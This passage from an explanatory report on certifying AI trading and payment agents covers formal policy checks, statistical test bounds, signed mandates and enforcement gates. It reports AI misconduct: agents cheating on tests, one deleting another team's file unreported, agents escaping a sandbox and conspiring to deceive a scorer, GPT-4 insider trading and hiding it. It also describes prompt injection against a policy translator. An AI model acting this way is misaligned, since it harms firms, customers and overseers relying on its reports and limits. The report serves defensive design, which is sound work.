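- Each trade may use up to 10% of the capital that remains. Ten trades can spend about $52 million.
- All the day's trades together may use up to 10%. The agent can spend $8 million.

Lean would accept any of these, and the kernel would enforce whichever one it was given. If a compliance officer meant the third reading but got the first, the agent would have ten times the intended authority.

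Rashie answers that Aristotle corrects itself. If it confuses a strictly decreasing sequence with one that may also stay level, Lean rejects the faulty proof and Aristotle tries again. That works in mathematics because someone has already fixed the statement to prove. In policy translation, Aristotle writes the statement itself, so Lean has nothing to compare it with.

Contradictory rules could be worse than ambiguous ones. The protocol stores policies partly as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and without checking that they are consistent with each other. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so two conflicting axioms could let the system prove that every order complies. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, so a conflict is more likely to block orders than to release them.

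Other work on translating policies with language models makes weaker claims. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that the translation "carries no formal guarantee", since the model may drop a clause, distort a condition, or add a rule that the text does not support. One of its checks is that every relevant requirement has at least one formal rule. This check would catch a missing limit, but all three readings above would pass it. They would also pass the strict automatic check in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates instructions into Cedar. That check looks for syntax errors, departures from a set data format, and contradictions.

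An attacker could exploit the same weakness by rewording text that the translator reads. The translator might then give a forbidden action the formal name of a permitted one, and the kernel would approve it. Rashie proposes stripping out untrusted text first, then using a fixed table to link financial terms to formal names. As a last defence, the agent's tools would run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer. A sandbox can confine malicious code, but approved orders are supposed to leave it, so a wrongly approved trade would still reach the market.

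An easier safeguard is to test the translation with examples. Before the translation, a compliance officer marks a few dozen orders as allowed or not, including awkward ones such as the twelfth order of $450,000. The firm then runs the formal rule on the same orders, and any disagreement reveals an error in the rule or an ambiguity in the policy. A programmer can write a plain dollar limit by hand in a line or two and skip the translation. Policies such as "avoid trades that could look manipulative" are much harder to formalize, and the firm may have no formal rule for them worth proving anything about.

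### Three thousand clean trials

Evidence about the agent's own judgment has to come mostly from tests. Suppose a firm runs an agent through 3,000 independent trials and it never breaks a rule. The true breach rate may still be above zero. If *p* is the probability of a breach in each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest breach rate that is still plausible after such a result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

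*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one breach at least 95% of the time.

An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could therefore pass this test and still commit about ten breaches a day. The real number might be zero, but 3,000 trials cannot show that. The firm needs 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one breach a day, and 7.5 million to lower it to one breach in a year of 250 trading days. A single breach in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the firm adjusts the agent and repeats the same trials until it gets a clean run, it has mainly learned that the agent can pass those trials.

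The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the agent's real work. If 60 of the 3,000 simulate a market crash, the bound for crashes alone is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, which allows up to 500 breaches on a crash day with 10,000 decisions. If none do, the test gives no bound for crashes. Repeating scenarios can also weaken the bound. If the 3,000 trials are 30 runs of each of 100 scenarios, and the agent tends to do the same thing each time it meets a scenario, the firm has closer to 100 independent trials and a bound closer to 3%.

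Adversaries weaken the bound further, because they search for inputs that make the agent fail. The testing company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, if attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them against the hardest model has a 95% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse whatever worked.

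### Conformal risk control

A firm can also use labelled test data to decide which actions an agent may take alone. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for this, and *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phone apps. Each proposed action gets a risk score between 0 and 1. The agent carries out actions that score at or below a threshold and holds back the rest.

To set the threshold, the firm needs *n* past actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. For any candidate threshold, let *k* be the number of harmful actions that would have gone through. *CORA* chooses the highest threshold for which

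(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the rate of harm the firm will tolerate. With 999 labelled actions and an *α* of 1%, *k* can be at most 9, so the threshold rises until just before a tenth harmful action would get through. On average, the share of new actions that are both harmful and executed then stays at or below 1%. This is true even if the risk scores are poor. Poor scores lower the threshold, so the agent does less on its own.

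*CORA* describes the 1% setting as a cap on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, which slightly overstates the guarantee. The formula divides the number of harmful autonomous actions by the number of all proposed actions, including those the agent held back. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

Even 1% is high in finance, since at 10,000 decisions a day it allows up to 100 harmful actions daily. An *α* of 0.01% would need at least 9,999 labelled actions, and none of the harmful ones could get through. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which roughly means new actions come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A market crash or an adversary breaks this assumption too.

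*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) aims for a bound that holds at every point in a stream of decisions, not just on average. On mathematics problems, with a tolerated error rate of 40%, the method acted on 88% of the easiest problems but only 6% of the hardest. A bank would want the same kind of sorting, with easy cases going through and hard ones going to a person. On a stream of healthcare exam questions, the tolerated error rates were 20% to 30%, which is still too high for a bank to run payments, and the method acted on more than half of the questions only at 30%.

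A bound on the average can also hide a high rate in one part of the agent's work. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore controls the risk of an agent's tool calls separately for each role. *G-CARB* (2026) sets a risk budget for harm from a combination of steps, such as twelve orders of $450,000.

### How often agents cheat in tests

The newest broad comparison is Gray Swan's test of "reward hacking", meaning that an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

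The test covers 20 models. These are some of the results from December 2026:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the 25 scenarios count as the independent trials, even a perfect score could not rule out a cheating rate of up to about 11%.

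Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, not trades or loans, so the percentages do not carry over to a trading desk. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Some support comes from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, cited by Faisal, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is a reason to distrust a model with a high cheating rate, but it does not make a low rate reassuring. A different test can also produce a different ranking. Google's newest Gemini models, for example, were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For an agent that processes invoices from strangers, that resistance may matter more than the cheating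 rate.

Agents can also attack the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A certification test therefore needs a scorer the agent cannot reach and records it cannot edit.

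In the best-known test in a financial setting, run in 2023, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. The model received a tip about a merger, traded on it although it had been told this was forbidden, and then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current models. The design is still a good template for a firm's own tests, because it gives the model both a profitable way to break a rule and a chance to hide the breach.

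### Who signs

A signature gives someone a reason to ask for evidence, although it adds none itself. In the simplest arrangement, the firm certifies its own agents. A case study in the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft describes how some banks with more mature controls review an agent, approve it for use within defined boundaries, and record its certified status and permitted scope in a central inventory. This suits agents that several parts of a bank reuse, because the same boundaries apply to each use. The case study is short and gives no figures on how often these banks refuse or withdraw a certificate.

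A certificate from the team that built the agent is not worth much. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a standard for AI agents, sets out separate roles in its *Response to Consultation* on the draft. The agent's owner presents the case for it, a separate risk function challenges the tests and limits, and internal audit checks that the controls work. An outside assessor joins if the firm lacks the necessary skill, independence or access. AIUC also warns that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot show whether controls are adequate in the finished system, which includes the prompts, tools, permissions and approval points that the firm has added.

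AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, includes controls for which tools an agent may use, rate and transaction limits, and logging of tool use. In a hypothetical example about unauthorised refunds, an independent tester tries to make the agent take forbidden actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The assessor reports the findings, the fixes and the remaining risk, and the institution decides whether to accept that risk. The example includes human approval of sensitive actions only as a supplemental control, "where selected". A bank that buys a certified agent should therefore not assume that any of the agent's actions will be sent to a person for approval.

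AIUC also connects the standard to insurance, with audits that help a company get cover for losses its agents cause. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a financial reason to want a strict audit. Policy caps and exclusions weaken this incentive, and so does combining certification with insurance, because the business gains customers by letting them pass. Insurers also learn from claims, but there may be none if an agent wrongly refuses loans and nobody contests the refusals.

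ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's management system. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* points out that it does not test whether the oversight of a particular model works. EthicAI also worries that firms will classify a use as lower risk than it is to reduce the oversight required, and wants someone independent to challenge the classification before deployment. EthicAI and AIUC both sell assurance, so they have a commercial interest in recommending outside review. Their narrower point, that a certificate should name the exact system and use it covers, does not depend on who does the review.

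For the share portfolio, the two comments suggest that the certificate the head of risk signs should list the versions of the model and the gate, the number and type of trials, and every failure, as well as the limits and the expiry date.

### Expiry and recertification

An expiry date covers slow changes that nobody notices. Sudden changes need their own triggers. AIUC lists many, including a new model version or provider, new prompts or tools, changes to permissions or approval thresholds, a new customer group, and a serious incident. It prefers to retest only what a change affects, provided the firm can demonstrate that the rest is unaffected. For the share portfolio, that might work as follows:

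| Change | Proof about the gate | Tests of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Still holds | Run them all again |
| The firm raises the order limit to $1 million | Redo it if it depends on the old number | Add trials with larger orders |
| The agent gains access to a second broker | Holds only if those orders pass through the gate | Add trials with the new broker |
| Volatility doubles | Still holds | Check that the trials included such markets |

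A model update is the most disruptive of these, because the 3,000 clean trials tested the old version and give no bound for the new one. Even a small update can matter. In Han's credit experiment, a routine refresh moved an applicant across the lender's threshold. The firm should also use some fresh cases each time, since developers may have tuned the agent to the old ones. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data.

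Critics object that a certificate goes out of date too quickly to be useful. Gray Swan's tracker has reports, dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, on five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A certificate can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. EthicAI describes how a bank might certify an agent for one purpose and then reuse it for others, until the certificate is only a label. Stephen T, writing as an independent fraud specialist in *Response to Consultation*, argues that trust in an agent "decays in seconds rather than review cycles", because someone can steal its credentials or change its code at any moment.

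Stephen T's remedy is a light check each time the agent acts. The system confirms that the agent's credentials are valid, its authorisation is the current version, and nobody has suspended its certificate. Deeper reassessment follows only after an event such as a code change or odd behaviour. This deals well with stolen credentials and withdrawn approvals. It does not help if a vendor changes a hosted model without changing its version name, because the agent would still pass every check.

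To catch silent changes, the firm can run a fixed set of test cases every night. With 300 cases, it has a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the breach rate to 1%, but it will miss a rise to only 0.1% about 74% of the time. Where a vendor controls the updates, the Financial Stability Board's draft suggests a contract that requires the vendor to give the bank timely information, along with other controls to compensate.

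Firms could avoid much of this by staying with the version they certified, but they might then be keeping a less trustworthy agent. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as the older Claude Opus 5.

The most convincing reply to the objection is to rely on the agent's certificate as little as possible. A gate outside the agent does not change when the model does, so a proof about the gate still holds after every update, and the limits cap the loss even if the new model is worse. The firm can then lower the limits after an update and raise them again as evidence comes in. The portfolio agent might send every order to the portfolio manager for the first few days, then act alone up to $50,000, and return to its $500,000 limit after a new round of trials. With an update every month, though, the manager would spend much of the year approving small orders.

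## Signed mandates and chains of delegation

The portfolio agent's $500,000 and $5 million limits are stored in the asset manager's own systems, so a broker that receives an order from the agent cannot see them. Banks and merchants have the same problem when an agent requests a payment or makes a purchase. A signed mandate attaches the limit to the request in a form the recipient can check.

### Signatures, expiry and revocation

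A digital signature relies on two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software uses the private key and the text of the mandate to calculate the signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text. If someone changes "$500,000" to "$5,000,000" in the signed mandate, the check fails.

The agent also needs its own key, because otherwise anyone who copied the mandate could use it. The mandate can include the agent's public key, and the recipient then requires the agent to sign each request with the matching private key.

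An expiry date limits how long a mistake or theft can do harm. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a sample banking rule under which permission to send money covers one call and expires after 30 seconds. A permission that short doesn't need a cancellation procedure, but a mandate to manage a portfolio until the end of June does, because its signature stays mathematically valid even if the portfolio manager changes their mind. The manager has to publish a revocation, and recipients have to check for it before they act.

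Checking the revocation list for every request is slow, so a recipient may keep a copy. If a broker refreshes its copy once a minute, a revoked agent can keep trading for up to a minute. If the agent tried to place twenty orders of $450,000 in that minute, $9 million in total, the $5 million daily limit would stop it before the revocation did. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design from the identity company ChainIT, accepts a recent copy for low-risk payments but requires a live check for high-risk ones. A stricter option is to refuse every request once the copy is too old, but then an outage of the revocation service stops every agent that depends on it, including one trying to sell a falling share.

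### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) specifies in detail what a mandate for a firm's agents should contain. The design borrows from the Italian law of mandate, under which one person acts in another's name, so that lawyers, auditors and engineers can all read the file. Racioppi acknowledges that no settled legal doctrine yet treats such a file as an act of delegation.

A mandate has eight parts. For the share portfolio, they might look like this:

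| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number |
| Principal | The portfolio manager, with a verified identity |
| Agent | Its key, its deployment and its model version |
| Scope | A list of permissions, called grants |
| Conditions | Market hours only, for the stated purpose of rebalancing |
| Validity | 1 April to 30 June |
| Delegation policy | May pass authority to execution agents, one level down |
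| Signature | The portfolio manager's, covering everything above |

The mandate includes the model version, so it stops matching the agent when the vendor moves to a new version. That is a natural time for the firm to check whether the agent's certificate is still valid.

Each grant covers one tool, such as the function that places share orders. It sets constraints on the tool's inputs, an oversight class and, optionally, a quota. The three oversight classes determine how the system handles a matching action. It allows the action under *auto*, holds it for a person under *confirm*, and refuses it and records the attempt under *forbid*. The system also denies any action that no grant covers.

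Quotas cap a rate or a running total, and they interact with the classes in a way that is easy to miss. Once an action would exceed its quota, the grant no longer covers it. If the firm wrote a single *auto* grant with a $5 million daily quota, Mandato would therefore deny the twelfth order of $450,000 instead of sending it to the portfolio manager. To get an escalation, the firm needs two overlapping grants:

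- *Auto*: share orders up to $500,000, with a quota of $5 million per day.
- *Confirm*: share orders up to $5 million.

The twelfth order no longer falls within the first grant but does fall within the second, so it waits for the manager's approval. An order for $800,000 also waits for approval. An order for $6 million falls outside both grants, and the manager cannot approve it.

Overlapping grants can undermine each other, as overlapping policies can in *AESP*. Under Racioppi's decision rule as written, one matching *auto* grant allows an action even if a newer grant forbids it.

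Racioppi deliberately keeps the constraint language small. It can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range, an identifier that starts with a set prefix, or the presence or absence of a field. It cannot express a general program, so each check finishes in a predictable time and produces a one-line explanation, such as "800,000 is above 500,000". No AI model takes part in the decision. The language can't express some sensible limits, such as a cap of 1% of a share's average daily turnover or a test of whether a sale reduces risk, because they need a calculation. Another system would have to do the calculation and pass the result to Mandato, which then depends on that system being right.

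Racioppi has no test results yet but commits to measuring performance. For *auto* decisions, the added delay should be at most 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of cases, and the log should contain every action even when servers crash. Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm actions, how often they abandon the request, and what share of pilot users' needs the constraint language can express. The specification has more than 170 requirements but leaves open how quotas should work when one agent delegates to another, which is where cumulative limits are most likely to fail.

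### AP2 and the card networks

Mandato assumes that one organisation writes the mandate and runs the system that enforces it. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer, merchant and card issuer may have no direct relationship. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for such purchases in September 2025. Work on the standard has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards.

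AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the agent's authority between two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise they approve an "open" mandate with constraints, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a specific purchase. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates allow one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200 and expire after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs closed mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then check the signatures and confirm that the purchase meets the constraints.

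Everyone who checks a mandate has to read its numbers the same way. The documentation defines the maximum amount in whole cents, yet one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. A program that read this as cents would allow a payment of only about $1. Reading cents as dollars is more dangerous, because the sneaker mandate's $200 limit, stored as 20000, would become $20,000.

AP2 has no equivalent of Mandato's *confirm* class, in which the principal decides in advance which actions need approval. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant or the company that supplies the payment credentials can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase. This is a form of escalation, but the merchant has a mixed incentive to use it because it wants both to avoid disputes and to make the sale.

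Cumulative limits are harder to enforce because whoever checks a payment must know what the agent has already spent, and a merchant knows only about its own sales. AP2 lets a user set a total budget for repeated payments. It tells the shopping agent not to reuse an open mandate while an earlier purchase is pending, and suggests that ordinary code guard the agent's key to prevent this. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to, so part of the protection depends on the shopping agent's own software.

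The card industry's technical body, EMVCo (2026), identified the same gap in a draft framework on 1 September. It noted that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a shared record of what the consumer authorised, which the parties can consult and update. EMVCo calls the proposed solution "Intent Services" and took comments until 30 September. Until such a record exists, a budget across several merchants is most reliable when one company, such as the card issuer, sees every payment.

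The card networks' schemes deal more with identity and evidence. Blackburn and colleagues say that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, it links a consumer's identity, instructions and transaction outcome in one tamper-resistant record. The Paypers reports that Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2, and that consumers, merchants and card issuers can refer to the record in a dispute.

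The networks have since begun to work together. Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, reported in August that about two dozen firms had joined an alliance to standardise authorisation and risk management. In September, The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) described a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework for recognising trusted agents, under which networks and wallets keep their own risk controls. Recognition alone does not prevent a genuine and reputable agent from spending more than its user allowed. Support for mandates is also optional in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for shopping through agents. Its August 2026 version applies AP2 mandates only if both the merchant and the platform declare support for them.

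### Spending limits in blockchain wallets

The recipients of some blockchain payments do not need to check a mandate, because a payment over the limit cannot settle. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys two main ways to enforce such limits. With a token allowance, the owner records on the blockchain that an agent may move up to, say, 500 units of a digital currency, and the currency's program rejects anything beyond that. A smart-contract wallet, which is an account controlled by a program, can apply more complex rules, such as rate limits and caps on cumulative spending.

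This solves AP2's budget problem for payments from that wallet, since the program that keeps the running total also approves or blocks each payment. It also limits the damage if a thief steals the agent's key, provided that the key cannot change the wallet's rules. But the program cannot distinguish a good purchase from a bad one. A payment of 400 units to a fraudster is within the allowance, and blockchain payments are usually hard to reverse. Zhang and colleagues call this "misuse under valid authorization".

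*AESP* instead puts its checks in software around the signing key. The software refers a payment to the owner if it fails any of eight checks, such as whether the address is on the permitted list or whether the recipient has been paid before. The owner must also confirm any increase in a spending limit with a fingerprint or other biometric. These protections hold only if the agent has no other way to reach the key. A compromised agent with direct access could sign anything.

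### Two sub-agents with $3 million each

An agent with a large task may pass parts of it to other agents, so the recipient of an order has to check a chain of mandates. The usual rule is that authority cannot increase from one step to the next. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives a sub-agent only the permissions shared by its parent and its own role, and the sub-agent inherits all of its parent's prohibitions. If the portfolio agent may trade shares but not futures, and the sub-agent's role covers both, the sub-agent may trade only shares. Mandato adds the rule that an action needing confirmation cannot become automatic further down the chain. In *AGENTCAP*, the software in front of each tool checks every link for a valid signature and for revocation, so revoking one link disables everything below it.

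Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never increases along a chain of delegation, provided each sub-agent starts with its parent's past spending counted against its limit. Otherwise, an agent could spend $4 million of its $5 million limit and then give a sub-agent a new $5 million limit.

Muruaga also inserted an attacker's command into the agent's work to test the full system, which includes checks on the agent's declared task and on dangerous combinations of actions. The success rate for data theft fell from 75–100% to zero across four kinds of task, and the success rate for manipulation fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system also lowered agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings.

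Suppose the portfolio agent has its full $5 million for the day and gives two sub-agents $3 million each. Both mandates pass the shrinking rule because $3 million is less than $5 million, but together the sub-agents can spend $6 million. This doesn't contradict Muruaga's theorem, which compares each agent only with the one above it in a single chain, because authority doesn't grow along either chain.

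*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) builds on the kind of rule that *Concordat* uses, under which the sub-agents' allowances must add up to no more than the parent's. If the parent has $5 million and the first sub-agent receives $3 million, only $2 million remains for the second. The firm could instead let each spend up to $3 million from a shared pool of $5 million, which is more flexible but requires both to reach the same counter before every order. Zhu and Wang prove that if the connection between the sub-agents fails, they cannot both safely keep spending from an undivided pool. With a fixed split, each can continue spending its own allowance.

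Even a correct split can fail when messages get lost. Suppose the first sub-agent has bought $2.55 million of shares and the second has used up its $2 million. The first sends a final order for $450,000, but the broker's reply never arrives, so it is unclear whether the order went through.

| Event | If the system refunds the money after a timeout | If the system keeps the money charged |
|---|---|---|
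| No reply arrives | $450,000 goes back to the portfolio agent | $450,000 stays reserved |
| The second sub-agent asks for more | It gets $450,000 and spends it | It gets nothing |
| The broker reports that it filled the missing order | The day's total is $5.45 million | The day's total is $5 million |

Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain payment charged against the agent's allowance until there is reliable proof of what happened. If the broker confirms that it never executed the order, the money becomes available again. If nobody can find out whether the order was executed, the system permanently writes off that part of the allowance. This is safer, but an agent may have to stop trading with part of its real allowance unspent.

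Zhu and Wang cite earlier work that documented 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets in production systems. They checked their protocol with formal models and with two database processes that they deliberately crashed. The protocol stayed within budget, and the tests detected a version made faulty on purpose, which refunded after a timeout. They did not test the protocol with a real broker or bank, and its guarantee holds only if every payment goes through a gateway that gives trustworthy evidence of the outcome.

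### One approval covers one payment

*Provable Authority* includes an example of how a person's approval should fit with a standing mandate. Jane, the finance director of a fictional company, may approve supplier payments up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorizes a procurement agent to pay only approved cloud-services suppliers, up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, and the agent may not delegate this authority further.

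A $3,800 invoice from an established supplier goes through without human approval. Later in the month, with $5,000 of the allowance left, the agent submits two $4,000 payments at the same time. The system reserves money for one and rejects the other.

The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. It can prepare the payment but not make it, so Jane and a second approver have to agree. Each approves a digest, a short code calculated from the payment's details, including the payee, the destination account and the amount. If someone changes the destination account after Jane approves, the code no longer matches and both must approve again.

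After the payment, the agent's limits are still $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, because Jane and her colleague approved the $50,000 on their own authority. A $6,000 invoice the next morning therefore needs a person's approval, even if it comes from the supplier that Jane has just approved. If approvals raised the limits, an agent could gain authority by asking often enough. The firm still has to decide whether approved payments count towards the monthly total. If they did, the $50,000 payment would leave the agent unable to pay anything alone until the next month.

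### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key authorised a particular text, but not that this person was entitled to do so. A portfolio manager whose authority stops at $2 million can sign a mandate for $5 million, and the signature will still be valid. Blackburn and colleagues therefore check each mandate against a company record of who may grant what. In effect, this extends the shrinking rule to the person at the top of the chain.

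A signature also doesn't make an action wise. Racioppi writes that "constraints bound authority, not judgment". An agent can stay within its mandate and still repeatedly buy overpriced shares. Every signature could also be genuine in the cases that Blackburn and colleagues list as remaining risks in their design, including an approver deceived by a fake invoice, colluding employees, and wrong data from a trusted source.

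It is also hard to know what the signer understood. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the terms, but ordinary code displays them to the user, so the agent cannot show one set of terms and have the user sign another. The user can still approve a budget far larger than the task needs. In one of AP2's two trust models, the agent's provider signs instead of the user, and the merchant has to trust that the provider obtained the user's consent first.

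A firm that tests its formal rules on sample orders could show managers the same orders before they sign a mandate and ask which ones the mandate would allow.

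## The gate that checks each action before it takes effect

A signed mandate relies on the enforcement gate to block orders, and the gate can do this only if orders have no other way to reach the market. The gate's position therefore matters as much as the quality of its tests.

### Instructions and gates

A firm can write "never place an order above $500,000" in the agent's instructions. The model processes this along with the rest of its input and usually complies, but if it sends an order for $800,000 anyway, the broker may fill it. The firm can enforce the limit by routing the agent's orders through a gate that holds the only login to the broker. The agent can still propose an $800,000 order, but the gate won't send it without approval.

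*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked as a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell. The researchers counted the sessions in which it traded with itself, which can create a false impression of market activity.

| Control | Sessions with a self-trade |
|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 10 of 30 |
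| A one-sentence reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 |
| A gate that rejects self-trades | 0 of 30 |

The reminder helped a lot and did not detectably reduce how much Sonnet traded, but two failures in 30 sessions are too many for a firm to call it a limit. The gate rejected 16 attempted self-trades during the experiment, so the zero failures with the gate do not mean that Sonnet behaved better. The gate also cut Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%, mainly through a separate rule on how many prices Sonnet could quote at once.

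Similar evidence comes from real-money trading in *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on prediction markets for 57 days. Code outside the models capped each position at 15% of the account and rejected trades the account could not pay for. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two rules were the only risk controls that held, and that the models frequently ignored the risk guidance in their prompts. The six models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and current models may follow such guidance better.

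An agent can also break a rule without producing any error message. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents on airline customer service, with tools that would carry out any properly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, an older model, the booking database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. Four simple gates raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. One gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but another was right only 5% of the time. A firm should therefore review a sample of what each gate blocks, as well as what it lets through.

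Many trading agents have no such gate. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 systems for trading options, including interfaces from eight brokers. Of the 22 that could place orders, only 10 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model. Seventeen of the 26 could execute trades with no mandatory human step. The sample includes many small open-source projects, so it does not show how common gates are at banks.

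### Complete mediation

Complete mediation is the requirement that every action pass the check every time, whatever route it takes. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 as a principle for protecting information in computers. For an agent, this depends in practice on who holds the passwords and keys. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent has no credentials for the bank or broker. A separate connector holds them and must get permission from the gate before each action. An engineer maintains the list of actions that need permission, and the agent cannot edit it.

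If the firm overlooks even one route around the gate, the agent can exceed its limit. The portfolio agent might have a web browser that is still logged in to the broker, or permission to edit a database that another program uses to send payments. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such bypasses from their guarantee, because a gate cannot stop an action that never reaches it. A firm can look for them by comparing the broker's list of trades with the gate's log every evening. Any trade missing from the log took another route, but this check finds it only after it has happened.

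The check also has to be independent of the agent. The interface of the broker tastytrade requires the agent to do a trial run of each order, which produces a code that the agent must use within 60 seconds. Wang and Saxena point out that this only confirms that two requests from the same agent match.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012 shows what happens when checks are in the wrong place. The program that failed was a conventional order router, with no AI, that split customers' parent orders into child orders for the exchanges.

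The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old function called Power Peg. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started sending child orders. It should have stopped once each parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and it never retested the function.

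The router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight did have controls, but none of them stopped the orders:

| Control or warning | Why it did not stop the orders |
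|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders | They came before the router, which created the extra orders |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market | It did not apply to orders received before the market opened, such as the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | It had no link to the system that sent orders |
| Screen showing positions | Staff had to watch it and know the limits, and it lagged in heavy trading |
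| 97 automated emails before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

Knight lacked two automatic checks. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which would have shown that the parent orders were already complete. The other, required by the Market Access Rule, would have blocked new orders once Knight reached a firm-wide capital threshold. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so if the $2 million limit had blocked orders, it would have stopped them in about one second at that pace.

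Knight's staff had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

An AI agent's gate therefore belongs after the last component that can create, split or repeat an order. If the portfolio agent passes a $450,000 purchase to an execution program, a gate between the two would approve the purchase once and would not detect if the program sent it repeatedly.

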